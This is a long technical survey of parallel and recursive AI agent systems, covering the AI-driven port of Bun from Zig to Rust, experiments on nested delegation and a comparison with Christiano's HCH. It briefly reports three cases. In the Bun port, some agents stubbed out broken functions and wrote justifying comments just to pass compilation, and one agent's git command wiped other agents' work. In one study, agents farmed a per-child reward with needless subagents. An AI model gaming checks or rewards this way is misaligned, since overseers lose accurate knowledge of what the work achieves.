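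Suppose two agents translate two files that both use this request. One decides that the request owns the connection and should free it, while the other assumes the server does. Each file looks reasonable alone, but together they may not compile, or the program may free the same memory twice. Neither agent can tell who owns the connection from its own file, because ownership depends on where the whole program creates and last uses the connection.

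Sumner therefore started with a workflow that traced how the program used every struct field in the codebase. For fields whose lifetimes were hard to express in Rust, one agent proposed a lifetime and two others tried to find fault with it. The workflow saved the results in a table for all later agents to follow. Sumner had also spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Further reviewers then checked the table and the guide for contradictions, and Sumner read both.

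This added a stage at the start of the project, but afterwards agents could translate files without waiting for each other. Cursor's planners do something similar when they settle a shared question before delegating. Sumner's agents had far fewer questions to settle, though, because the Zig code already determined the division into files, the functions in each one and what they should do. An agent whose file called a function in another file could largely predict what the Rust version would look like before anyone had written it.

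### Writing without a compiler

Sumner first tried the process on three files. For each file, one agent wrote the Rust version, two reviewed it, and a fourth applied their suggestions. Using four new agents for each of the 1,448 files would take about 5,800 agents, which would require at least six runs under the present limit of 1,000 agents per run.

The full run went wrong within about two minutes. All the agents were working in one copy of the code. One ran a git command that sets aside all uncommitted changes, including the other agents' work, and another ran a command that discards such changes. Giving every agent its own copy would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned slow commands, such as compiling, and all git commands except those that commit a specific file. He later used four copies of the code, with 16 agents in each.

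The writers now had no automatic check on their work, only the reviewers. Like Cognition, Sumner withheld the writer's reasoning from each reviewer, and he also told the reviewer to assume that the change was wrong. In one case, the new code asked a library to close a connection to another process. Rust freed the connection's memory before the library had finished closing it, so the library would have used invalid memory. The code compiled, so the compiler wouldn't have caught this.

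The agents wrote up to 1,300 lines a minute and finished in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. Sumner writes that none of the code worked at that point.

### Compiler errors and tests as a list of jobs

To make the Rust code compile faster, Sumner split it into about 100 packages. Some of these had circular dependencies, which Rust doesn't allow, and untangling them revealed about 16,000 compiler errors. For each package, the workflow ran the compiler's check once, grouped the errors by file and shared them out.

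Sumner counts 64 agents at this stage, in 16 groups of one fixer, two reviewers and one agent to apply the reviews. The reviewers have to wait for the fix, and the last agent has to wait for the reviews, so fewer than 64 were probably busy at any moment unless each group worked on several batches at once.

Some agents, told to get everything to compile, replaced broken functions with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Carlini had warned about flawed checks of this kind.

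Once the code compiled, the program crashed on startup. Until that was fixed, every test would have failed for the same reason, much as every agent hit the same bug in Carlini's kernel. The agents got Bun's individual commands working first and then ran the test suite, where each failing test could be a separate job. In the automatic test runs that followed, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 in two days.

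According to the hourly counts in Sumner's chart of the port, about 3,800 of the 6,502 commits were made on May 6, the day the agents worked through the compiler errors. The port continued for another eight days, mostly on tests and clean-up. Commits vary in size, so commit counts are only a rough guide to how much work ran in parallel.

Bun's test suite is written in TypeScript, a language based on JavaScript, so the same tests could check both the Zig and Rust versions. On one version of Linux, the suite has 60,624 tests, which make nearly 1.4 million checks. Cursor's agents had only SQLite's manual to work from, while Sumner's had a working program, its source code and this test suite. The port is therefore strong evidence that agents can translate a large program in parallel, but much weaker evidence that they can design one that way.

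Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* reported that the port came to about 750,000 lines of Rust, passed 99.8% of the existing tests, and took eleven days from first commit to merge. Sumner later wrote that the whole suite passed on every platform before he merged the port on May 14, with no tests skipped or deleted.

### Cost and mistakes

By Bun's figures, the port cost around $165,000 at list prices before the merge, more than eight times as much as Carlini's compiler. The agents read 5.9 billion new tokens, reread 72 billion that the model had already processed (92% of all input), and wrote 690 million. They wrote roughly 900 tokens per line of finished code, so most of their output must have been reasoning, reviews, tool calls and code they later replaced.

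The bill doesn't include Sumner's own time. He spent most of the eleven days reading the agents' output and having Claude change the workflows when something went wrong. He thinks that porting the code by hand would have taken three engineers who knew it about a year, and that in practice nobody would have done it. There was no single-agent run to compare against, so it isn't clear how much time the parallel agents saved.

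By July, users and developers had found 19 regressions from the port, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Bun's Zig code called a function inside an `assert`, a check that something is true, and Zig runs that function in every build. The Rust version used `debug_assert!`, which release builds omit along with the function call inside it, so part of Bun's development server failed only in release builds. A reviewer comparing the two versions line by line could easily miss this difference.

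Another bug came from a placeholder that nobody replaced. An agent set a block size to 64 and commented that a later phase would supply the real value, which was as high as 2,048. Large projects hit the resulting limit on file names. The temporary substitutes in Cursor's browser carried the same risk.

About 4% of the Rust code is inside blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler allows operations whose safety it can't check. Some of these blocks are unavoidable because Bun uses C and C++ libraries. Sumner expects the share to fall as developers move away from a literal translation.

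### What became of the port

The new version fixes 128 bugs in the last Zig version. In one test, building the same project 2,000 times in a row used 609 megabytes of memory, down from 6,745. The team kept working on leaks and program size after the merge, so not all of the improvements came from the translation itself. The team also ran 11 rounds of AI security review and set up continuous testing with random inputs, which led to about 15 further fixes.

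Willison (2026) called the project "an extremely sophisticated piece of agentic engineering". Anthropic switched Claude Code to the Rust version of Bun on June 17, and Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his own copy of Claude Code. Sumner says that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux after the switch and that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". The software company Prisma also used the Rust version for the public beta of a hosting service.

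On July 19, Willison noted that Bun's other users could get the Rust version only as a preview, and that the latest full release was still the Zig version from May.

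## Recursive delegation in experiments: what deeper trees add

Subagents that can start their own subagents form a tree. Cursor's planners start subplanners, and Claude Code allows three levels of subagents by default. In most experiments so far, the first level brought most of the benefit, and further levels made little difference or did harm. The main exceptions are tasks whose subtasks can themselves be split, when given to a strong model or one trained to delegate.

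### Size, waiting time and errors

Suppose every agent above the bottom level starts five subagents. A tree with one level below the root has 6 agents (1 + 5), and a tree with three has 156 (1 + 5 + 25 + 125). If each agent at the bottom makes one model call, and every other agent makes one call to divide its task and one to combine the results, a tree with k levels below the root has a serial depth of 2k + 1 calls. Going from one level to three raises the serial depth from 3 calls to 7 and multiplies the number of agents by 26.

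Errors are a bigger problem. If each agent succeeds 99% of the time and any failure spoils the result, the small tree succeeds 94% of the time (0.99⁶) and the large one 21% (0.99¹⁵⁶). The drop comes mostly from the number of agents rather than the number of levels. One orchestrator with 125 direct subagents would still succeed only 28% of the time, and it would have to read 250,000 tokens of reports, at 2,000 tokens per report. No agent in the large tree has to read more than 10,000.

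Checking makes the large tree much more likely to succeed. Suppose a checker reviews every agent's result, never rejects good work, and gives a failed agent one more try. If it catches every failure, a mistake gets through only when an agent fails twice, and the tree succeeds 98% of the time. If it catches 80% of failures, the tree succeeds 72% of the time. The checks raise the serial depth from 7 to 11 calls, not counting retries. Retries near the top also repeat a lot of work, because if one of the root's subagents divided its task badly, its whole branch of 31 agents has to start again.

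These figures assume that agents fail independently, but copies of the same model may not. In the extreme case, all 156 agents would fail on the same 1% of tasks and succeed on the rest. The tree would then succeed 99% of the time without any checks, but retries would not help, and a checker running the same model would probably miss the same mistakes.

Errors can also spread from one agent to the next. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted one error in the first stage of pipelines with three to seven stages. Three kinds of error, including conflicting outputs, corrupted every later stage. Agents partly recovered from ambiguous instructions, and they got around faulty tool calls by redoing the calculation themselves. In a tree, a mistake in how the root divides the task can affect every branch. But in many tasks, a failure affects only part of the result. For example, one wrong entry in a list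 of board members leaves the others correct.

### ReDel: letting agents choose the tree

Zhu, Dugan and Callison-Burch (2024) ran an early test of recursive delegation with *ReDel*, a toolkit from the University of Pennsylvania. Its root agent can hand a task to a new agent, which can either do it or divide it further, without a person designing the tree in advance.

ReDel has two ways to delegate. With DelegateOne, the parent waits for its child to finish, although a model that can make several tool calls at once can start several children and wait for them all. With DelegateWait, the parent keeps working and has to collect each result later, so it may never collect some of them.

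The experiments used DelegateOne and compared recursive agents with a single agent running the same model, GPT-4o, on three benchmarks. FanOutQA questions draw on many Wikipedia articles, such as how many people the world's five largest banks employ in total. TravelPlanner tasks involve planning a trip that meets a budget and other constraints, and WebArena tasks involve using websites.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Recursive agents | Best published result at the time |
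|---|---|---|---|---|
| FanOutQA | 310 | 39.4% | 49.4% | 36.5% |
| TravelPlanner | 180 | 0% | 2.8% | 1.1% |
| WebArena | 271 | 16.2% | 20.3% | 35.8% |

The TravelPlanner result amounts to five valid plans. On WebArena, the best published system had worked examples in its prompt, while ReDel's agents had none.

Part of the gain came from forcing the root to delegate. In the main experiments, the root had no search or browsing tools of its own. ReDel's *EMNLP Demo Experiments* include a version whose root did have them, and it scored 42.9% on FanOutQA. Adding delegation raised the score by 3.5 points, and taking the root's tools away raised it by another 6.5. A GPT-4o root with cheaper GPT-3.5 children scored 25.5%, far below GPT-4o alone.

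Zhu and colleagues found two common failures in the logs. In "overcommitment", an agent delegates too little. It takes on a task that is too big, fills its context window with search results, and sometimes loses track of the original question. In "undercommitment", an agent does no work and passes its whole task to a child, often because it wrongly assumes that the child will have better tools. The child may do the same, and the chain continues until it reaches a depth limit or runs out of time.

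GPT-4o delegated too little (overcommitment) in 23% of runs on FanOutQA, 41% on TravelPlanner and 31% on WebArena. It delegated too much (undercommitment) in 11%, 0.5% and 45%, respectively. These are rough counts based on the shape of the tree. Any run with at most two agents counted as overcommitted, even if the question needed only one. GPT-3.5 overcommitted more often than GPT-4o and undercommitted less often, so the stronger model was more willing to delegate but sometimes delegated too much.

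ReDel rejected any delegation that repeated the agent's own instructions word for word, but a slight rewording gets past that check. *LCM* (2026) describes a stricter rule that every nested delegation must hand over only part of the agent's responsibility. The task shrinks at each level, so the chain must end even without a fixed depth limit.

Zhu and colleagues didn't compare a tree limited to one level with a deeper one, so their results support delegation but don't show whether nesting added anything.

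### Recursive language models: calling a model on pieces of a text

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) applied recursion to texts too long for a context window. The system stores the text as a variable in a Python session. The model first sees only a description of the text, including its length and a short opening passage. It then writes code to inspect the text, cut it into pieces and call a model on each piece. A few lines of code can start thousands of calls, and the answers stay in variables unless the model prints them.

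For example, an OOLONG task might be to find the most common kind of question in a list of thousands. The model can write a loop that sends 100 questions at a time to another model for labelling, then count the labels with ordinary code. OOLONG-Pairs is harder because the answer depends on pairs of entries, so the work grows with the square of the list's length.

The first version of the paper used one level of calls below the root, and a later version tested up to three. The GPT-5 runs used the smaller GPT-5 mini for the calls below the root.

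| Levels below the root | GPT-5, OOLONG | GPT-5, OOLONG-Pairs | GPT-5, questions about code | Qwen3-Coder, OOLONG | Qwen3-Coder, BrowseComp-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.0 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 43.5 | 46.0 |
| 1 | 56.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 48.0 | 44.7 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 26.0 | 68.0 |
| 3 | 58.0 | 76.0 | 58.0 | 32.0 | 68.7 |

GPT-5 given the text directly scored 44.0 on OOLONG and 0.1 on OOLONG-Pairs. On OOLONG, almost all the benefit of recursion came from the first level, as you would expect for a task that needs only one round of labelling. On OOLONG-Pairs, two more levels added 18 points and raised the average cost per question only from $0.33 to $0.39. This is the study's best result for deeper nesting, but it comes from only 20 questions.

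The second level also gave each child its own Python session, whereas a child in the one-level setup is a plain model call that can only read its piece of text and answer. Some of the gain may therefore come from being able to run code.

Extra levels of delegation lowered Qwen3-Coder's scores on OOLONG and the questions about code, and barely changed its score on OOLONG-Pairs. Zhang and colleagues blame syntax errors, which the model made often and which spread once its subagents were also writing code. But adding a second level raised the same model's score on BrowseComp-Plus by 23 points, so syntax errors can't be the full explanation.

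All calls in these experiments ran one after another, which made the system slow. The accuracy gains therefore did not come from running calls in parallel, although calls on separate pieces of text could easily run at the same time.

In *Think, But Don't Overthink*, Wang (2026) tried a second level of recursion with two other models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On OOLONG, DeepSeek scored 42.1% with one level and 33.7% with two, while Kimi scored 60.0% and 55.0%. Kimi scored highest, 86.6%, with no recursion. On an easy task, finding one phrase in a long text, DeepSeek without recursion was always right and took 3.6 seconds. With two levels, it was right 70% of the time and took 344.5 seconds. In one case, the model was asked to find a "magic number" hidden in the text but listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead.

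Each condition had 20 questions and a single run, so the drops on OOLONG could easily be chance. The increase in running time is too large to be chance. Wang's results are a good reason not to use recursion on easy questions, but only weak evidence about the second level of recursion.

### Recursive Agent Harnesses: every node a full agent

The children in a basic recursive language model can't open files or run commands. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (Lumer, Paul and colleagues, 2026) gave every node those abilities, along with web search and a planning step. For a large job, the parent writes a script that starts many subagents in parallel, much like a Claude Code workflow. Each subagent can write such a script too, down to a default limit of three levels.

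They tested the system on 199 tasks from Oolong-Synthetic, with texts from 1,000 to 4 million tokens. All the systems below used GPT-5.

| System | Own tools | Calls to further models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 given the whole text | No | No | 59.22% |
| Recursive language model | No | Yes | 64.38% |
| Codex coding agent | Yes | No | 71.75% |
| Recursive Agent Harness | Yes | Yes | 81.36% |

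Lumer and colleagues attribute the 9.6-point gain over Codex to the harness, because both systems use the same model. But they took all three baseline scores from another paper, so differences in prompts or settings could account for some of the gain. The 95% confidence interval, 4.2 to 14.8 points, is too narrow because it leaves out the uncertainty in the baseline scores.

Lumer and colleagues didn't vary the depth, so their study can't show what the deeper levels added. The task hardly needs more than one level, because the system has to read many separate entries and then count or compare them. Lumer and colleagues also contradict themselves about how often the system delegated. They write that the parent started subagents by script in every run, and later that it answered directly in a few runs.

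They didn't measure tokens or running time either. One of their examples has 1,772 entries in 536,000 tokens of text. If each entry got its own subagent, and each subagent needed 3,000 tokens of instructions and background, the instructions and background alone would total 5.3 million tokens, ten times the length of the text. Giving each subagent 20 entries would cut this to about 270,000. The parent chooses the batch size, so token use could vary enormously between runs. Lumer and colleagues expect caching to reduce the price of repeated text.

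### Training a model to nest

The strongest evidence for deep trees comes from *Recursive Agent Optimization*, by Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Amazon (2026). They trained one small model to act at every level of the tree and rewarded each agent for solving its own part, whereas Moonshot had trained only the orchestrator at the top of Kimi's swarm.

The test was a crafting game with invented recipes, where an item may need ingredients that the player has to craft first, and those may need ingredients of their own. The model trained only on items with four to six layers of ingredients. On harder items, with seven to nine layers, the recursive agents succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 20% for a single agent trained on the same tasks. The whole task fit in the single agent's context window, so running out of context doesn't explain the gap. On the hard items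 that both could craft, the recursive agents took 2.8 times as many steps but finished 2.5 times faster.

Kim and colleagues found that teams of agents did badly at crafting in PlanCraft, but Gandhi and colleagues trained their agents to delegate and had them craft items with many branches that agents can work on separately.

The trained model nested more deeply for harder items, sometimes beyond the six levels it had in training. For questions about very long transcripts, almost all successful runs used a single level, in which each subagent read one piece of the text. Gandhi and colleagues didn't retrain the model with a limit of one level, so it's unclear how much further levels helped.

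When agents earned a bonus for each child that succeeded, they learned to start many children on easy, unnecessary jobs, and their success rate eventually collapsed. Basing the bonus on the share of children that succeeded avoided this.

### Nesting and successive rounds

A long chain of steps can come from nesting agents or from one orchestrator sending out several rounds of subagents. The table compares the two, with five subagents each time a task is split. In the last row, the orchestrator reads each round's reports and writes the next questions in the same call.

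| Arrangement | Agents | Serial depth | Reports the root has read before its last questions go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| One level, one round | 6 | 3 calls | 0 |
| Three levels, one round | 156 | 7 calls | 0 |
| One level, three rounds | 16 | 7 calls | 10 |

A three-level tree and an orchestrator with three rounds take equally long. The tree covers much more, but its agents write all 125 bottom-level questions before any of them has been answered, so it can't follow up on what it finds. The orchestrator can use ten reports when it writes its last five questions. A system could do both if every agent above the bottom of the three-level tree ran two rounds, but the serial depth would rise to 29 calls.

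Some questions need successive steps, however many agents are available. One question in Gandhi and colleagues' research test asks for the release year of a film about a legend. The agent has to identify the historic Southeast Asian state the question describes, then its last ruler, then the legend that involves him, and finally the film that tells it. Each step needs the answer from the one before.

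However, they can guess. If there are five plausible states, five agents can look up all five last rulers while another works out which state is right, though four of those lookups will be wasted. If each ruler appears in five legends, looking one step further ahead adds 25 lookups, so guessing soon requires too many unless there are few candidates.

The recursive agents answered 40% of these 50 questions correctly, compared with 24% for the single agent. On questions that both answered, the recursive agents took 18 times as long. Only 1.6% of their delegations ran at the same time as another, compared with 83.9% in the crafting game. Nesting gave each step a fresh context and more effort, but it saved no time because each step had to wait for the one before.

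*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) makes a theoretical case for deep nesting too. It argues that a system with a fixed number of levels can solve only the kinds of problem that a single agent could solve by managing its context well, for example by summarising it. Nesting extends what a model with limited context can compute only if the depth can grow with the problem. This result is about what can be computed with unlimited running time, so it doesn't show whether a third level is worthwhile on a particular task.

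Nested subtasks also don't require nested agents, because one agent can work through an outline with several levels. Starting an agent for every heading adds runs and messages. *Spine* (2026) recommends recording the structure of subtasks separately from who does them.

### Experiments that vary depth and width

Some researchers use "depth" to mean successive turns and "width" to mean parallel work. In *WideSeek-R1*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to direct one level of subagents in filling in large tables from the web. Extra turns soon stopped helping, while extra parallel subagents kept raising the score. The trained team scored 40.0% on WideSearch, compared with 28.1% for a trained single agent. Width doesn't always need subagents, since a single research agent in *W&D* (2026) did better and needed fewer turns when it made several tool calls at once.

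In *When to Use Subagents*, Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately varied the maximum number of agents and the maximum number of levels. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single agent scored 51.5 on a research benchmark and 53.6 on a set of everyday tasks.

| Maximum levels below the root | Research, up to 4 agents | Research, up to 6 agents | Everyday tasks, up to 4 agents | Everyday tasks, up to 6 agents |
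|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.2 | 53.7 | 71.8 | 64.0 |
| 2 | 54.9 | 48.9 | 66.4 | 60.2 |
| 3 | 52.2 | 49.1 | 63.2 | 56.8 |

Deeper trees generally scored lower. On the everyday tasks with up to four agents, their agents also read up to 47% more tokens. Four agents, including the root, did best on both benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues link this number to the structure of the tasks. The everyday tasks had an average of 2.8 places where only one dependency connects one part of the work to the rest, and cutting a task at those places leaves about four parts.

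This experiment is the most direct test of nesting, but its trees are tiny. Four agents can reach three levels only as a chain, with one subagent under each agent, so the deeper trees had to be narrower. The parent also waits while its child works. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about large parallel trees such as Cursor's.

For bigger trees, He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, offers a mathematical model. Suppose an agent that receives b findings passes each one on with probability C·b^(−δ), where C is at most 1 and δ measures how much crowding hurts. An agent working alone on N findings passes on

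C·N^(1−δ)

of them. In a tree with k layers of agents, each agent receives only N^(1/k) findings, but every finding has to survive k summaries. The expected number that reach the answer is

N · (C·N^(−δ/k))^k = C^k·N^(1−δ).

Smaller contexts reduce the loss at each layer, but the extra layers cancel out this gain exactly, and each one also multiplies the number of surviving findings by C. He estimates C at 0.57 and δ at 0.34 from records of research agents. If he also allows for misunderstood instructions, about 14 of 125 findings would survive in a lone agent's answer, 7 with one level of subagents and 4 with two.

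In return, the root reads less. It reads 125 findings when it works alone, about 11 reports with one level of subagents, and 5 with two. Reading less helps because a mistake that enters the root's context stays there, while a subagent's context disappears when it finishes. Weighing the two effects, He finds that one or two levels of subagents are best (two or three layers of agents, counting the root).

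The estimate of C is the weak point in He's analysis. It is based on how often an agent mentioned a search result in its next turn, but agents should ignore irrelevant results. A subagent's report to its parent contains material the subagent has already judged useful, so the loss at each handoff is probably smaller than He's figures imply.

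## How the deployed systems compare with HCH

An orchestrator with subagents resembles a person consulting copies of themselves, and the resemblance is closer in Cursor's system, where planners start subplanners. But developers use subagents to finish sooner or to keep text out of a context window. Christiano proposed HCH as something for a machine to imitate, because he wanted a machine that could become more capable than a person and still judge things the way that person would.

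### What HCH was for

Christiano first posted *Humans Consulting HCH* in January 2016 and republished it in 2018. Nobody can build an endless tree of people, so the post also defines versions that a real system could run. In one, an algorithm predicts what a person would say after consulting that same algorithm. In another, an algorithm looks for the answer that a person would rate highest after consulting the algorithm. Christiano hoped such systems could match the ability of the underlying algorithm and stay faithful to the person's judgment, but he suspected that the predicting version would fall short on ability.

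Christiano and colleagues developed the idea into a training method, iterated amplification, for tasks that are too big for a person to demonstrate or grade. One of their examples is choosing between two designs for a public transport system. Building both and seeing which works better would take about ten years per data point. Instead, copies of a model could estimate the costs, forecast ridership and look for risks, and a person could then weigh their answers. This takes value judgments, such as how much disruption during construction is acceptable. No outside score defines a good answer, so the model has to learn the person's goals from how the person combines the answers.

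At first the model answers at random, and the person can answer only the easy questions. The model learns to copy those answers. With several copies of the improved model to consult, the person can answer slightly harder questions, which the model then learns too. If this keeps working, the model ends up approximating the answers of an enormous tree of people. Nobody has to run that tree, because each round of training uses a single level of delegation and the finished model answers directly. Cursor, by contrast, runs its whole tree on every project.

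Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the person. Two of them show how little it depends on parallel work:

- In one task, the model applies a shuffling rule to a number many times. To apply it 16 times, you apply it 8 times and then 8 more times to the result. Run as a tree, this takes 16 lookups in sequence.
- In another, it adds up the values of all six-digit binary strings that match a pattern such as 0\*\*1\*\*, where a star can be either digit. The pattern splits into one with 0 for the first star and one with 1, and so on down to 16 strings. All 16 lookups can run at once.

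Parallel agents would speed up only the second task. Amplification worked on both, because one copy can start after another has finished. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the hand-written program, depending on the task, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct examples. But the program was already written to divide each problem. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiments did not show whether people can divide real problems.

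### Weak and strong HCH

In the basic version of HCH, often called weak HCH, a person receives a question and returns an answer, and nothing else passes between people. Alex Zhu's *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, also describes strong HCH, in which people can message each other directly and read and write a shared memory.

The extra channels help when a task needs knowledge that takes a long time to build up. Eliezer Yudkowsky described this bottleneck in *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, where each copy runs for at most one day in total. Zhu's example is a person who has to design a rocket but doesn't know calculus. In weak HCH, every copy starts with the same knowledge and has to learn the rest from one question and the answers to its subquestions. In strong HCH, the copies can accumulate what they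 learn in the shared memory, though Zhu admitted to being somewhat confused about how this would work in detail.

Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* is more exact. Ought was an organisation set up to test whether people could solve hard problems by dividing them this way. Its account adds two things to plain questions and answers:

- A pointer is a label that stands for a piece of data. People can pass it on without reading what it stands for, which lets them handle a list far too long for any of them to read.
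- A follow-up message continues an earlier conversation. Each reply comes with a pointer to the other person's new state, and the old state remains available. You can therefore ask two different follow-ups from the same point, and neither affects the other.

Some deployed systems have close equivalents to parts of HCH. The scripts in Claude Code workflows keep results in variables that the main agent never reads, much like HCH's pointers. A fork starts with a copy of the whole conversation, so it resembles a follow-up to a saved state in HCH.

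### Property by property

| | Weak HCH | Strong HCH | Deployed systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sits at a node | A copy of one trusted person | The same | A language model, sometimes a cheaper one at the bottom |
| What passes between nodes | A question and an answer | Also pointers and follow-up messages | A task description and a handoff, often with changes to files |
| Shared, changing world | None | A shared memory in Zhu's account, none in Ought's basic design | Often a code repository |
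| Depth | Unlimited | Unlimited | Usually one level, sometimes several |
| Can the parent ask again? | Yes, but to a fresh copy | Yes, with the earlier conversation intact | Yes, usually in a new round, sometimes while the subagent is running |
| Does the output train a faster model? | Yes, when used for amplification | The same | Not in the companies' published descriptions |
| What is rewarded | Nothing in HCH itself; amplification trains a model to match the helped person's answers | The same | Often the final result, as in Kimi's training |

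The first row matters most for safety. If you trust one person's judgment, you have some reason to trust a tree made of copies of that person. An orchestrator's judgment comes from its training, and the user supplies only the request and perhaps some corrections. Developers depart from Christiano's plan because they don't build their orchestrators to imitate a particular trusted person. Using a model to divide questions is consistent with the plan. In the 2018 experiments, a second model learned to imitate how the hand-written program divided questions, to save calls to that program.

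Unlimited depth makes HCH much larger than any deployed system. If everyone asks ten questions, a tree with ten levels below the root has more than 11 billion people. Cursor's peak of about 2,000 agents would fill such a tree only a little past the third level. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that unlimited depth also causes a logical problem. The definition requires only that everyone's answers fit with the answers they receive, and many sets of answers might do so. For example, if everyone passes the question down unchanged and repeats whatever comes back, any answer is consistent. ReDel's agents did something similar when they kept passing on their whole task, but a depth limit stopped them.

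The designer of a real system also has to decide what a parent does while it waits for replies. Ought considered three options for human workers, each of whom had only 15 minutes. First, the worker could wait with the clock paused, but might keep thinking, which would break the time limit. Second, a new worker could take over from the previous one's notes after each reply. Third, the worker could write a short program to combine the replies and then leave. Ought preferred the second option. Anthropic's lead agent waits, as in the first option, and keeps its context. A Claude Code workflow is close to the third option, and both have the drawback that a program written in advance can't respond to a surprising reply unless it calls another agent.

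### The board-members query as an HCH tree

The closest match is Anthropic's request for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. As an HCH tree, it might start like this:

```
Who sits on the boards of the information technology companies in the S&P 500?
├── Which companies are these?
├── Who sits on the board of the first company?
│   ├── Who does its latest annual filing list, and what is the date?
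│   └── Who has joined or left the board since that date?
├── Who sits on the board of the second company?
│   └── (the same two questions)
└── (and so on for the other companies)
```

The person at the top has to wait for the list of companies but can then ask about all of them at once. Suppose there are 70 companies, and asking, answering and combining each take one step. The tree then takes 354 steps and has a serial depth of 9, so it could run about 39 times as fast as one person taking the same steps in order.

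Anthropic's system divides the question in much the same way, though it would probably give each subagent several companies. The people in the tree would need access to company filings, but Ought accepts searches of sources like Google and Wikipedia as long as the information changes slowly compared with the time the task takes. A company's board rarely changes during a search, and the search doesn't affect who is on it.

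### Two agents and one file

Suppose two agents have to add features to the same file. In weak HCH, each person receives the text as part of the question and returns a proposed new version, because there is no shared file to edit. The two versions can still conflict, but neither person can overwrite the other's work, and their parent can ask someone how to combine them.

In a shared repository, an agent can affect others without sending anything to its parent. During the port of Bun, one agent ran a git command that set aside everyone's uncommitted changes. No parent had asked for this, and the affected agents got no message about it. Ought kept data unchangeable to rule out this kind of interference, so that each person could have the simple job of returning whatever would help the person who asked. If an edit can affect distant parts of the tree, it is much less clear what a helpful person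 should do.

Strong HCH in Zhu's account does have a shared memory, so it is more like a code repository. But the FAQ gives no rule for what happens when two people write to the same place. Carlini's locks and Cursor's neutral agent both deal with this case.

Ought considered tasks where each action changes the world, such as a conversation with a user, and warned that people with direct access would interfere with each other. It suggested two solutions. One is to provide access through a pointer that nobody can copy. Whoever passes it on loses access, so only one person can act at a time. The other is to give nobody in the tree direct access to the world. The tree receives a record of everything observed so far and returns a single action. Someone carries out the action, adds the result to the record and runs the tree again.

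Both are very close to Yan's rule that only one agent should write. Cognition reached the rule after failures in its product, and Ought reached it by asking what each person in a tree could sensibly be responsible for. Rerunning the whole tree after every action would take a lot of work, so Ought also proposed marking the parts that a new observation affects and redoing only those. Claude Code's relaunched workflows use a cruder method, rerunning everything after the first change.

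### Factored cognition, with people and with books

HCH is useful only if dividing questions works. The factored cognition hypothesis holds that people can do hard thinking by splitting it into many small pieces that each need little context. This is a much stronger claim than saying that big jobs can be divided. A firm can split a merger between lawyers and accountants who each spend months on it, but factored cognition requires that someone who has never seen the merger can do a useful piece of the work in 15 minutes.

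Ought tried this with people in its relay programming experiments, where programmers took ten-minute turns at a hard puzzle, each continuing from the previous person's notes. This tests a chain of short turns, which Ought calls iteration, rather than a tree. Carlini's compiler agents also relied on notes from earlier sessions, although each session was far longer than ten minutes of human work. If experiments with strangers taking short turns fail, they are weak evidence against the hypothesis, because people may need practice at writing such notes. Christiano thought nobody yet knew whether short pieces of thinking would add up to the work of one person thinking for a long time.

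OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied the idea to a real task. A model summarised short sections of a book, then summarised those summaries, and so on until only one summary was left. The researchers describe this as a specific form of iterated amplification, with two simplifications. They decided in advance how to divide the book, and they trained the model on the smallest pieces first instead of using the whole tree.

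Suppose a book has 100,000 words and each summary is a tenth as long as its source. The model makes 100 summaries of 1,000-word sections, then 10 summaries of those, then a final one of 100 words. That is 111 summaries with a serial depth of only 3. A person can grade any of them after reading about 1,000 words, without reading the book. The project's purpose was to let people supervise a task that would otherwise take them many hours per example. The finished summaries were sensible, but they matched the quality of human ones for only about 5% of books.

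In this arrangement, whoever summarises the first chapter doesn't know the ending, so they may miss a remark that matters only because of how the book ends. Someone who read the whole book would notice that the remark matters. The separate security and architecture reviewers in Anthropic's guide have the same problem.

### What deployed systems show about small pieces

Deployed systems support the weaker claim, that broad searches divide well. They provide little evidence about the stronger one because their pieces aren't small. At 250 words a minute, a person can read about 3,750 words in 15 minutes, or roughly 5,000 tokens. The 200,000-token window of Anthropic's 2025 system holds 40 times as much, about ten hours of reading. A subagent can also search, run code and revise its conclusions many times before it reports, so using ten subagents is more like hiring ten consultants for a day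 each than asking ten people for a quick answer.

The recursive language models of Zhang, Kraska and Khattab come closer, because each call can be limited to a short piece of text and a narrow question. They helped GPT-5 a great deal on tasks that required labelling or comparing thousands of entries. But a model can easily label one entry without seeing the others. The hypothesis is interesting because it is supposed to cover harder thinking too, such as designing a database, and nobody has done that by splitting the work into pieces that small.

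In 2023 Christiano gave a 50% chance that dividing a task so that each part sees only some of the context would obviously improve performance, by about as much as letting a model reason in writing before it answers. He had no strong view about more complicated ways of dividing tasks unless context length was a serious limitation. So far, the size of the benefit has depended heavily on how much context length limits the single agent. Kimi's swarm lost most of its lead on BrowseComp once the single agent could clear its context, and in most of the comparisons at equal cost a single agent did about as well as a team or better.

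Amplification sets a lower standard than those comparisons, however. For Christiano and colleagues, ten copies working together need only beat one copy by some margin, however much compute they use, because the model can learn from the better answers and then produce them with less compute. A swarm that uses four times the tokens for 3 extra points could be a poor product but still a good source of training data. A vote over several attempts could also produce better answers to train on, so this doesn't favour dividing the task in particular.

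### Nodes that see too little to judge

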